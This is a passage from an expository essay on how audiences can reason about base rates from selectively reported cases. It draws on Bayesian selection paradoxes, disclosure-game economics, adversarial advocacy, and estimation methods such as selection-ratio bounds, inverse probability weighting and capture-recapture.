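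### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 Dawid made an argument that seems to exempt Bayesians from correcting for selection. Suppose researchers test several treatments and then estimate the effect of whichever did best. Classical statistics requires them to adjust for that choice. But a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether they picked the treatment before or after seeing the results. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes Dawid's conclusion that for a Bayesian "the face-value approach is fully valid".

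This is correct for anyone who sees all the data. If a listener can see all ten flips and an advocate underlines the heads, the underlining adds nothing, because the listener could have predicted it from the flips. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, make the same point formally. Knowing that one treatment's result was the largest changes nothing if the calculation already includes every result, but it usually matters if the calculation includes only that one. An advocate's audience is in the second position because it sees only the examples the advocate chose.

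Selection sometimes doesn't matter, even to someone who sees only the selected result. Imagine a bag with equal numbers of heads-biased and tails-biased coins. A reporter draws a coin, flips it three times and puts it back, repeating this until a coin gives three heads. Eight in nine coins that give three heads are heads-biased, so the probability that the reported coin is heads-biased is 0.89, the same as if the reporter had drawn only one coin and it had given three heads. But if the reporter keeps flipping the same coin in sets of three until a set comes up all heads, this will eventually happen whichever way the coin is biased. A listener who hears only about the successful set should therefore keep the probability at 0.50.

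According to *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), Mandel and Rinott drew this distinction in 2007 for experiments with a probability of success p. Selection made a difference if all the experiments shared one p, but not if each had its own p, drawn independently from the prior.

Senn, in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), applied Dawid's argument to drug screening. The compounds' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of a compound's true effect is then one-fifth of its measured effect. In a simulation, Senn took a random compound from each of 500 batches of ten and the compound with the highest measured effect from each of 500 other batches. The slopes relating true to measured effects were 0.19 and 0.20, and differed only by chance. The highest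 of ten measurements does overstate the compound's true effect, averaging about 3.4 when the true effect averages about 0.7, but dividing by five already corrects for this.

Senn attributes this to the enormous amount of information in the prior. Knowing the exact distribution of the effects is like having already studied thousands of compounds in huge experiments, so the other nine in the batch add no information. In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) describes an exception. If a researcher takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20 and passes on only the highest mean, a Bayesian has to allow for the selection. With the same error as before, a treatment with no effect would show a best mean of about 3.1 on average, and dividing by five would still leave an imaginary effect of 0.6.

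Real batches often fall between these extremes, because the compounds in a batch tend to resemble each other chemically. Lu and Deng took Senn's version of this case, in which half of the variation in true effects is between batches, and calculated the exact answer for a winner measured at 3.25. The estimate is 0.40 when allowing for the selection, compared with 0.65 when ignoring it.

Technology companies face the same problem when they add up the benefits of the product changes that passed their tests. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at Meta deal with it. A Bayesian estimate of each winner's effect needs no extra correction for selection if the experiments test different changes and the company launches the winners, but it does need one if the company tests one change to its recommender system several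 times and uses only the tests that passed.

A base rate is a shared quantity by definition, since the whole pool has only one θ. An audience trying to learn θ from selected cases is therefore in the same position as the listener who hears about one coin's best set of flips. Dawid's argument helps only if the advocate hands over the full record.

Correcting for selection can itself mislead. *Bayesian Selective Inference* discusses another of Dawid's examples, a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 that reaches the reader only if it is positive. Suppose a researcher repeats the experiment until this happens and then reports 0.1. At face value, the best guess for the true mean is 0.1. Once the reader allows for selection, the mean that makes the report most probable is about −10, because a mean of zero would usually have produced a positive result much larger than 0.1. But with a mean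 of −10, the researcher would have needed more than 10²² attempts. A reader with a sensible prior would therefore dismiss a mean of −10, but a reader with a very wide prior would not. In a comment accompanying Senn's post, Dawid warns that selection can enormously increase the prior's influence, and that a conventional prior chosen without much thought may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

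Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by its error rate over many repetitions, don't use a prior and instead change what they compare a result with. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to compare a reported result only with results that would also have passed the filter. The standard example is the file-drawer problem, in which researchers report a result if it exceeds a threshold and put it in a drawer otherwise. The reporter who shows three heads whenever ten flips contain at least three always makes the same announcement, so comparing announcements gives no evidence for either coin. The Bayesian answer was slightly higher, at 0.59, because it also takes into account that the reporter had three heads to show.

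### When the listener doesn't know the rule

Davis writes that a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule will never be misled by selective reporting. "Never" is a little strong, since a heads-biased coin gives three heads or fewer in about 2 percent of ten-flip runs, and the listener will then wrongly conclude that it favours tails. But the reporter can't cause that bad luck. Davis is concerned about listeners who are mistaken about the rule. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. In 10,000 flips it gives about 100 tails, and a reporter can truthfully read out just those. If a listener thinks the reporter chose the flips without looking, and is wondering whether the coin favours heads or tails by 99 to 1, the odds in favour of tails will seem to be about 10²⁰⁰ to 1.

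Economists have defined this mistake precisely. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender runs experiments and discloses some of the outcomes to a receiver, who can't see how many experiments there were. The receiver's "naive belief" is the one that would be right if the sender had disclosed everything. If the sender reports three heads, the naive belief is 0.89, which would be right if there had been only three flips. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that a receiver who averages the visible items can be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a false model, in which the choice of items is unrelated to the truth, so careful arithmetic doesn't necessarily prevent the error.

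A listener who is unsure of the rule can assign a probability to each candidate and apply the formula to the mixture. Suppose there were ten flips, the reporter announces three heads without flip numbers, and the listener considers the three rules in the table equally likely. The probability that the coin favours heads is then 0.57. A reporter who shows three heads if possible would make this announcement 85 percent of the time, averaged over the two coins, compared with 17 percent for one who chose three flips beforehand and 14 percent for one who reads out every head. A list with no exceptions is therefore some evidence that somebody removed them. In this case, the probability that the reporter was showing three heads if possible rises from 33 to 74 percent.

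Even mild distrust can noticeably change the conclusion. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who gives weight τ to the stated source and 1 − τ to an alternative. Suppose a reporter claims to have chosen the three flips beforehand, and the listener is 90 percent confident that this is true but suspects that the reporter may be showing three heads if possible. After the reporter announces three heads, the listener's confidence in the claim falls to 64 percent, and the probability of a heads-biased coin is 0.78, compared with 0.89 under full trust.

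Comparing several reporters can expose one who selects facts differently from the others, but it doesn't help if they all select alike. Davis imagines a town where a third of all facts suit the Blue party, a third suit the Green party and a third suit neither. The Greens dominate, and anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones gets into trouble. A newcomer could interview everybody and hear the same three-to-one ratio each time. A newcomer who knew about this rule, however, could correct for it by counting each Blue fact three times. Davis therefore suggests that speakers who can't avoid filtering should at least tell their listeners how they filter, and concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A reply under the post points out that such disclosure is difficult. Topics become sensitive over time, so speakers would have to keep updating the list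 of things they don't discuss, and announcing that one avoids a topic can be risky just when it is becoming contentious.

### Demski's objection

A listener can easily average over three candidate rules. But in the LessWrong post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that averaging can't work for a listener who wants to be ready for any possible rule.

Demski's listener is a computer program with three reasonable-looking properties. It can learn any rule that a computer could follow, meaning that enough correct predictions will raise its confidence in the right rule above 50 percent. It believes that the speaker is honest and makes only true claims. And its beliefs are minimally consistent, so the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

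Now suppose the speaker recites all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, one after another without end, as a simple program could. At some point the listener becomes more than 50 percent confident that the speaker is doing this. It must then be more than 50 percent confident that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem, including those not yet stated. Since it trusts the speaker, it must also give each theorem a probability above 50 percent, and to be consistent it must give each statement that the axioms refute a probability below 50 percent. The listener's probabilities would then separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent, so no such listener exists.

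In the comments, one reader objected that the result has little to do with filtered evidence. The reader argued that the difficulty comes from expecting the listener to know now everything the speaker will ever say, and would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. A listener can't update perfectly on "Carol said X" without a perfect model of Carol, and may not be big enough to contain one. Demski replied that each assumption is compatible with the listener's hypotheses including a perfect model of the speaker, and that only combining the assumptions produces a contradiction. In the Bayesian notion of belief, a hypothesis immediately implies all its consequences, so the listener can't have any left to work out. Demski conceded that the result would be better framed as a limit on how richly a certain kind of reasoner can learn, and said the original framing came from thinking about a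 confusion over filtered evidence.

The objector seems right about where the difficulty lies. The argument requires a speaker with infinitely many things to say and a listener prepared for every computable rule. But a reader of customer testimonials has a finite list and a few plausible ideas about how the company chose it, so that reader can calculate an answer. The more ordinary risk is that the company's actual rule isn't among those ideas, and then the answer can be as wrong as 0.89 was for the reporter who read out every head.

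## What follows from the cases an advocate did not show?

A list of positive cases sets a minimum for the base rate, and it can also set a maximum if the audience knows enough about the search. An advocate who wanted every case and looked hard would be very unlikely to find only 12 if there were 500.

### How a thorough search gives an upper bound

Suppose an advocate lists 12 genuine positive cases from a pool of 1,000, so that the floor is 1.2 percent. Suppose also that the search had at least an even chance of turning up each positive case, independently of the others, and that the advocate listed everything it turned up. If the pool held T positive cases, the chance of a list of 12 or fewer would be at most

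[C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,12)] / 2^T

where C(T,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from T. This comes to 58 percent for T = 24, 6.1 percent for T = 34 and 4.5 percent for T = 35. By the usual 5 percent convention, 35 positive cases are too many to square with such a short list, but 34 are not. The base rate is therefore between 1.2 and 3.4 percent at the 95 percent level. The lower end is certain, so the whole risk of error is at the upper end.

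The answer depends heavily on how good the search was.

| Chance of finding each positive case | Most positive cases compatible with a list of 12 | Upper bound on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 16 | 1.6% |
| At least 50% | 34 | 3.4% |
| At least 10% | About 190 | About 19% |

An empty list can still be informative. If a search with a 50 percent chance of finding each case had found nothing, T could be at most 4, or 0.4 percent of the pool.

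The upper bound needs assumptions that the floor doesn't. The advocate must have wanted to list every case. A journalist who stops at 12 cases because the article is full gives no upper bound, and neither does a company listing its own failures. The even chance that a case gets listed must also cover every step between the event and the list. Snead named five steps that a fraud has to pass before it enters the Heritage Foundation's database. For half of all frauds to pass all five, each step would have to let through about 87 percent of the frauds that reach it. The figure of one half can't be worked out from the list, since 12 cases could be half of 24 or a tenth of 120.

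It also matters whether the advocate finds cases independently of one another. Suppose 300 more positive cases were in a single archive that the advocate had an even chance of getting into. Each case would then have an even chance of being found, but the advocate would find either all 300 or none. If the other 12 were easy to find, the advocate would list exactly 12 half the time, even though the true rate was 31.2 percent.

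Mistakes in the counts also affect the two bounds differently. Overstating the size of the pool leaves the floor valid but can push the upper bound below the true rate. False cases on the list make the floor unreliable but leave the upper bound valid, though higher than it needs to be.

### Unravelling

A company doesn't want to find and publish its own failures, so this method can't rely on the company to list them. But two economists argued in 1981 that a sceptical audience can make a company disclose its failures anyway.

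Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but can be vague. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller facing such buyers does best to state the true number.

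The same result happens in stages if customers start out more trusting. For example, there might be eleven equally common types of firm, with success rates of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, and customers who pay according to the success rate they expect.

1. If every firm keeps quiet, customers expect 50 percent, so the firms with 60 percent or more gain by proving their rates.
2. Customers now expect 25 percent from a silent firm, so those with 30, 40 and 50 percent speak up.
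3. The expectation falls to 10 percent, and the firms with 20 percent speak up.
4. It falls to 5 percent, and the firms with 10 percent speak up, leaving only those whose product never works.

Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves it for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always report everything, so he will report less only if the buyer's opinion of the product ends up at least as high as the full data would make it. The buyer is therefore never too pessimistic. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so he can't be too optimistic in some cases unless he is too pessimistic in others. His opinion must then match the one he would form from the full data, and the salesman has in effect disclosed everything relevant.

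Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, which suggests that a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

A buyer who assumes the worst that the disclosure allows would use the floor, m/N, as the estimate from a curated sample. If a firm with 1,000 customers shows 12 successes, the buyer would credit it with a success rate of 1.2 percent. If the real rate were higher, the firm would quickly prove it.

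### What stops the unravelling

The argument requires that the seller can prove the facts cheaply. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. For qualities that nobody can verify, he argues that a full warranty can take the place of proof. When proof is expensive, the worst firms don't provide it. For example, if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and proving one costs a firm as much as five percentage points are worth to it, every firm below 10 percent stays silent.

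*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) adds a case in which the seller's figure is exact but only the seller knows how old it is. If certifying the age costs anything, full disclosure can't occur. In the equilibria it studies, sellers pay for the certificate when their figures are fresh but not when they are sufficiently stale.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling can also fail because the audience has only a few choices. Suppose customers can only buy or not buy, and will buy if they expect a success rate of at least 60 percent. Of the eleven types of firm above, the nine with rates from 20 to 100 percent average 60 percent. If all nine say only that their rate is "at least 20 percent", customers buy from all of them. A firm with a perfect record gains nothing by proving it, because customers already buy from it.

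Doubt about what the advocate knows is the obstacle that matters most for curated samples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its earnings. If some managers have no forecast, a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for one of them, so only managers whose news is good enough disclose it.

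When a few firms have no figure to report, a larger number can hide bad figures by staying silent. Suppose again that success rates run evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but one firm in ten has never measured its own. Firms that know they are below about 24 percent then stay silent, and customers expect 24 percent from any silent firm. About two-thirds of the silent firms are hiding a bad figure. Even if only one firm in 100 has no figure, firms that know they are below 9 percent can stay silent.

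Dye's manager has one piece of evidence or none. Shin extended the argument to several pieces of good and bad news when the audience doesn't know how many pieces the sender has. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2023) calls the result a "sanitation equilibrium", in which the sender discards all the bad news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common thread in this research is that senders can't prove that they lack evidence.

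In a list of successes, then, each missing case counts against the firm, but less than a proven failure would. Suppose a firm has ten customers, each with an even chance of success, and learns the outcome for about half of them. It shows three successes. Each of the other seven customers then has a one-in-three chance of being a success the firm never heard about, so the expected success rate is 53 percent. The better an advocate's records, the more strongly a missing case suggests a failure. If the firm learns 90 percent of outcomes, the expected rate falls to 36 percent, and if it learns all of them, the rate is 30 percent, the lowest possible with three successes.

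Milgrom saw this limitation. His main result assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making N random and unverifiable, but left that work to others.

### Showing the best few of many

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Missing pieces no longer prove that the salesman is hiding bad news, since the buyer could not have taken in any more.

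In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) turned this model into a laboratory game. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Its balls are labelled A, B, C or D, in proportions of 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent if the urn is red and 10, 20, 25 and 45 percent if it is yellow. The sender sees the urn's colour, draws N balls with replacement, and shows up to K of them to a receiver. The receiver, who knows N and K, guesses how likely the urn is to be red. The sender earns more the higher the guess.

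The table gives the theoretical correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess when the sender shows the best balls and the receiver allows for that.

| Balls shown | No more drawn than shown | 10 drawn | 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

With only four kinds of ball, the report becomes uninformative once there are enough draws. In 50 draws, even a yellow urn yields at least three As 89 percent of the time, so the sender almost always shows three As and the receiver learns almost nothing. Farina and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed K as N grows, if there are finitely many kinds of evidence and every kind can occur in every state of the world.

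Three balls chosen from ten are more informative than three balls drawn with no choice. A red urn produces three As in three draws only 9 percent of the time, so most senders with a red urn have to show something ambiguous. In ten draws it produces at least three As 90 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a yellow urn. Three As are then weaker evidence for red, because a few yellow urns produce them too, which Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect. But showing fewer than three As becomes strong evidence for yellow, which they call the revelation effect. As the number of draws, N, increases, the revelation effect can outweigh the imitation effect at first, until N is so large that hardly anyone shows fewer than three As.

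Forcing the sender to fill all three places would do little good when N is large, because the sender wants to fill them anyway. The receiver would need to see more balls, or balls that someone else had picked.

### When the amount of data is unknown

Farina and colleagues tell the receiver how many cases the sender has, but readers of a company's website seldom know this number. Gao models a receiver who doesn't know it. The sender in that model has a large data set and can leave out any observations but can't invent them.

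In Gao's example, the sender wants to show that an algorithm for predicting rain is good. A good algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent, and the two differ mainly in how often they wrongly predict rain on dry days. Suppose a bad algorithm has made 900 forecasts: 360 correct predictions of dry weather, 180 correct predictions of rain, 270 false alarms and 90 misses, when it rained unexpectedly. By deleting 210 false alarms, 30 misses and 60 correct predictions of rain, its owner can keep 600 forecasts in exactly the proportions a good algorithm would produce. The owner deletes some correct predictions because the wrong proportions would reveal the tampering.

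Nobody can detect these deletions from the published data alone, so Gao concludes that the audience needs some idea of how much data the sender ought to have. The size of the data set then helps, because the owner of a bad algorithm has to discard a third of the data to imitate a good one. Gao calculates the audience's beliefs assuming that good and bad algorithms are equally likely at the outset and that the distribution of data-set sizes peaks in the middle of the possible range. If nobody could have more than 900 forecasts, showing more than 600 in the right proportions proves that the algorithm is good. Showing 450 raises the probability that it is good from 50 to only 57 percent, and showing 300 or fewer lowers it to 31 percent.

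These beliefs lead the audience to judge honest senders with little data too harshly, because it can't tell them apart from dishonest senders with more. The more precisely the audience knows how much data a sender has, the harder it is for a dishonest sender to pass for an honest one with less. If the audience knows the amount exactly, withholding cases no longer misleads it. An advocate may therefore gain by making the amount of data, N, public.

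Uncertainty about hidden data can also hurt the sender in other ways. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in secret. The sender always does worse than if secret experiments were impossible, provided that the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many the sender could run and that the sender would be tempted to run some after the ideal public experiment.

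### When chosen evidence is better than random evidence

The gain from choosing three balls out of ten also occurs outside urn problems. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares an evaluator who sees one random measurement with one who sees the highest of k measurements and knows k. Each measurement is the true effect plus noise. For example, a researcher might give a new treatment to the healthiest of k patients instead of a random one.

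If the noise follows a normal distribution, the evaluator is better off with the selected measurement. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, but the evaluator can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a random draw. With exponential noise, which has a much thicker upper tail, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24, so the evaluator would be better off with a random draw.

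In general, whether selection helps or hurts evaluators depends on F(x), the probability that the noise is at most x. Selection helps every evaluator, however they weigh false positives against false negatives, if −log(−log F) is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and hurts every evaluator if the function is concave. The function is convex for normal and logistic noise. For Gumbel noise it is a straight line, and the highest of k draws is a random draw shifted upwards by a known amount, so selection makes no difference. With uniform noise, selection helps evaluators who worry mostly about false positives and can harm those who worry mostly about false negatives.

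With normal noise, a single chosen measurement would eventually reveal the true effect as the number to choose from grew, although the convergence is extremely slow. The opposite happens with the lettered balls, because nothing can beat an A, while a normal measurement can always be higher. Many lists of examples are more like the balls, because each case is either a success or a failure. The audience might gain from the selection if each case came with a measured benefit, such as the hours a customer saved.

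The evaluator also has to know k, the number of cases the advocate chose from. An observed value of 1.54 could come from a real effect of that size with no selection, or from no effect and the best of ten cases. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about k tends to harm the evaluator, so their result supports telling the audience k more than it supports cherry-picking.

### When a weak case counts against the claim

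A true statement that mildly supports a claim can make that claim less likely when an advocate offers it as the best available. In the urn game, a randomly drawn B favours red by 25 to 20 and raises the probability that the urn is red from 50 to 56 percent. If B is the best of two balls, the probability falls to 40 percent. If B is the best of ten, it falls below 1 percent. Only one red urn in 400 would produce nothing better than a B in ten draws, compared with about a third of yellow urns.

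When the evidence comes on a continuous scale, one formula covers all these cases. The likelihood ratio for an item of strength x, shown as the best of N, is

(face-value ratio of x) × (F₁(x)/F₀(x))^(N−1)

where F₁(x) is the chance that a single item is no stronger than x if the claim is true, and F₀(x) is the same chance if the claim is false. Strong items are more common when the claim is true, so the second factor is below 1 and shrinks as N grows. The item counts against the claim once this factor outweighs its face value.

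A customer testimonial that praises only the helpful support staff may be a bad sign about a product with 10,000 users, because the company wanted to impress, had plenty of customers to ask and had room for a better story. The same testimonial from a company with two customers is a mildly good sign. It can also be taken mostly at face value if the speaker was answering an unexpected question or had a reason, such as confidentiality, to withhold something stronger.

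Even a suspicion that the advocate chose the ball should change the listener's estimate. A listener who thinks a B is equally likely to be a random ball or the best of ten should put the probability of red at 33 percent. If the listener sees only a 10 percent chance of selection, the probability is 51.5 percent, so nearly all of the B's support for red is gone.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) shows that a court can get this inference wrong even if everyone is rational. In its example, a defendant accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. At face value the video suggests innocence, though he could have raced across town. Its meaning also depends on which defendants would choose to show it. Suppose such a video is twice as likely to exist if the defendant is innocent. Suppose also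 that guilty defendants who have one always show it, while innocent ones do so only a third of the time because they fear it looks contrived. A jury that sees the video should then treat it as slight evidence of guilt.

Bull and Watson worry that the jury might guess the defendants' habits wrongly. If it thinks that mainly innocent defendants show such videos when in fact mainly guilty ones do, it will revise its view of the defendant's guilt in the wrong direction. Strong evidence avoids this problem because every defendant gains by showing it and the jury can take it at face value. They argue that excluding weak evidence can make verdicts more reliable when the person presenting it privately knows a great deal. This gives a rationale for the American rule that lets judges exclude relevant evidence that might mislead a jury. It is also a reason not to make too much of a weak testimonial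 without knowing something about how the company chose it.

### A second advocate on the other side

An opponent's list can provide the upper bound that the first advocate's list lacks, however thoroughly either side searched. If a company proves 12 successes among 1,000 customers and a critic proves 700 failures, the success rate is between 1.2 and 30 percent. If both have complete records and show everything that helps them, the two lists add up to 1,000 and the rate is known exactly.

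Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a contest between two parties leads even a naive judge to the truth. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, the conditions are that the parties are equally well informed, both have access to verifiable evidence of the truth, and at least one prefers the decision that a fully informed judge would make. That party can then always correct a misleading impression, so the judge, unlike Grossman's buyers, doesn't have to work out what anyone is hiding.

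The conditions fail if the critic has no access to the company's records, or if both sides benefit from staying silent. For example, two rival vendors of the same kind of software may attack each other's products, but neither gains by proving that such software rarely works.

Even when opponents are well matched, the amount of space each receives can bias the result. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* considers an audience that averages what it sees. Suppose two advocates each hold many studies. A fifth of each advocate's studies give the value 9 and the rest give 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high answer and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If each fills half the display, the audience sees an average of 6.5.

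The paper's remedy is to give each study its own slot, which stays empty if the study's owner withholds it. If two advocates have 100 slots each, and one fills 20 with 9s while the other fills 80 with 4s, the average is 5. A debate that pairs every success story with one failure has the same defect as the half-and-half display, since it suggests a 50 percent success rate whatever the true rate is. When both sides' studies come from the same distribution, giving each side the same number of slots leads to the right answer, though a less precise one than full disclosure would give. When the distributions differ, the answer may be wrong.

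Courts add a further safeguard by letting each side question the other's witnesses. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he soon added that it can make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a case in which there may be only a suggestive piece of evidence, or a decisive one as well. A party that shows only the suggestive piece may be hiding the decisive one. The opponent can ask questions that give some indication of whether it is, but honest witnesses sometimes seem to be hiding something too.

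In their model, cross-examination alone doesn't reduce the court's errors for a given body of evidence. The opponent designs the questions to make the witness fail as often as possible, not to separate honest witnesses from dishonest ones. Some errors shift from favouring the party under questioning to favouring the questioner. Each side also has less reason to gather evidence that the other may discredit, so verdicts get worse on average.

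If the witness's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions, the error rate for the same evidence falls below what it would be with no questioning at all. The follow-up restores the credibility of some dishonest witnesses, but it does the same for enough honest ones to more than offset this. Parties still have less incentive to look for evidence, and Fluet and Lanzi find that verdicts can become more or less accurate overall.

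## When can the true rate be recovered?

The lower and upper bounds on the true rate can be far apart. To get a single figure, the audience needs to know how likely the advocate was to show each kind of case. The arithmetic is then short, but those probabilities are hard to get. Antidepressant trials and vaccine side effects are useful tests because researchers in both fields found a fuller record to check against.

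### A list of positive cases only

Suppose every positive case in the pool had the same chance, a, of reaching the list. On average the list then holds aT cases, so m/a is an estimate of T, and dividing by the size of the pool gives

θ = m/(aN)

For example, a critic might list 30 failed projects among a firm's 2,000 customers. If each failure had a 20 percent chance of coming to the critic's attention (a = 0.2), there were about 150 failures and the base rate is about 7.5 percent. Random variation in which customers talked gives this estimate a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A wrong value of a can cause a larger error. The base rate would be 15 percent if the chance was 10 percent, and 3.75 percent if it was 40 percent. Setting a to 1 gives the lowest possible base rate, m/N, which is 1.5 percent here.

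Researchers can't get *a* from the list, so they have to measure it elsewhere, for instance by following known cases over time. They have done this for wrongful death sentences, using a survival model.

### A list with both kinds of case

Some advocates include a few unfavourable cases, and some sources, such as newspapers, merely prefer one kind. On average such a sample holds aT positive cases and b(N − T) others. Dividing one by the other gives

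(positive cases shown) / (other cases shown) = (a/b) × T/(N − T) = λ × θ/(1 − θ)

So the odds of a positive case in the sample are λ times the odds in the pool. Dividing the sample odds by λ and converting the result to a percentage gives the base rate. This correction doesn't depend on the size of the pool or the separate values of a and b, so it needs only one outside number, λ, while the correction for a list of positive cases needs two.

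If 90 percent of the cases shown are positive, the sample odds are 9 to 1, and the base rate depends on λ as follows.

| Selection ratio λ | Odds in the pool | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 891 | 0.01 | 1% |

An audience that can say only that λ is somewhere from 3 to 30 can say only that the base rate is somewhere from 23 to 75 percent. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AccretionLink*, derive the general range for a ranking service that decides which of a person's genuine posts a profiling program gets to see. If r is the share of positive cases in the sample and λ lies between L and U, then

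r/(U + (1 − U)r) ≤ θ ≤ r/(L + (1 − L)r)

An analyst who doesn't know whether the selection favors positive or negative cases can let λ range from 1/U to U. If U = 4 and 90 percent of the selected cases are positive, the base rate is between 69 and 97 percent.

Their λ describes a single draw. In a small pool, the selector uses up the favoured items, so a 9 to 1 preference for positive cases at every draw produces a lower ratio over the whole list. The odds formula above uses the whole-list ratio.

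### When the selection ratio could be anything

If nobody can put a limit on λ, the share of positive cases in the sample supports no conclusion about the base rate. The proof takes one step. Let r be the share in the sample, and choose any base rate θ strictly between 0 and 1. Then set

λ = [r/(1 − r)] / [θ/(1 − θ)]

An advocate with this selection ratio produces sample odds of r/(1 − r), the odds the audience saw. Any positive λ is possible, because the advocate can show the less favoured kind of case as rarely as necessary. A sample with 90 percent positive cases therefore fits a base rate of 1 percent if λ is 891, and a base rate of 99 percent if λ is 1/11.

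More cases don't help, because they only make the estimate of r more precise, and any θ can produce any r with the right λ. A Bayesian can still put a prior on λ and calculate an answer. But if the prior gives equal weight to λ = 3 and λ = 30, the answer will still be split between a true rate of 75 percent and one of 23 percent after a million cases.

If the audience knows N, the size of the pool, it can still set a floor and a ceiling on the true rate. For example, if the advocate shows 90 positive cases and 10 others from a pool of 1,000, the true rate is between 9 and 99 percent.

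### Weighting each case by its chance of appearing

Positive cases often differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half of the firm's 150 failures were loud, because the customer complained in public, and half were quiet. The critic has a 36 percent chance of hearing about a loud failure and a 4 percent chance of hearing about a quiet one. The average chance is still 20 percent, but a typical list of 30 will contain 27 loud failures and only 3 quiet ones.

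A critic who knows both chances can count each loud failure as 1/0.36 failures, or about 2.8, and each quiet one as 1/0.04, or 25. The weighted total is 75 + 75 = 150, the correct number of failures. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and Horvitz and Thompson published the standard version in 1952. If a sample includes both positive and negative cases, the estimated base rate is the total weight of the positive cases divided by the total weight of all cases.

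The three quiet failures account for half of the estimate. If the critic had heard about two or four of them instead, the estimate would have been 125 or 175. Cases that are very unlikely to appear make the estimate unstable, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Weighting cannot correct for cases that could never appear. If the quiet customers had signed confidentiality agreements, the list would contain no quiet failures to weight, and the weighted total would be 75 however many there were. Even if the critic knew that 200 of the 2,000 customers had signed, they could conclude only that there were between 75 and 275 failures, a base rate of 3.8 to 13.8 percent. An advocate who shows only successes gives every failure an inclusion probability of zero, so weights can recover the number of successes but not the size of the pool.

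Surveys can have a milder form of this problem. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a five-round study of COVID-19 antibodies in Munich. The study weighted its participants to resemble the city's population, but more and more test results were missing in later rounds. The weighted estimate used only people with complete data, which is safe if the missing data are ignorable but misleading if infected people were more likely to have missing data.

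Arruda and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated studies that included both kinds of selection. In round three, it estimated that 5.96 percent of people had antibodies, compared with 6.70 percent from weighting. In round five, the estimates were 11.73 and 11.19 percent. The network was more accurate than weighting in 1,000 simulated studies, but those studies followed the selection process it had learned. Nobody knows the true figure for Munich, so we can't tell which method came closer there.

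### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

Two compilers who searched separately can learn something that neither could learn alone. Suppose one list has 60 positive cases, the other has 40, and 20 cases are on both. The second compiler found 20 of the 60 cases on the first list, or a third. If that compiler also found a third of all the positive cases, then 40 is a third of T, and T is 120. In general,

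T ≈ (length of list 1) × (length of list 2) / (number on both)

The two lists together name 80 different cases, so about 40 are on neither. The method comes from counting animals, where researchers catch, mark and release some, then check how many of the next catch are marked. With lists this short, chance alone gives the estimated total a standard error of about 15.

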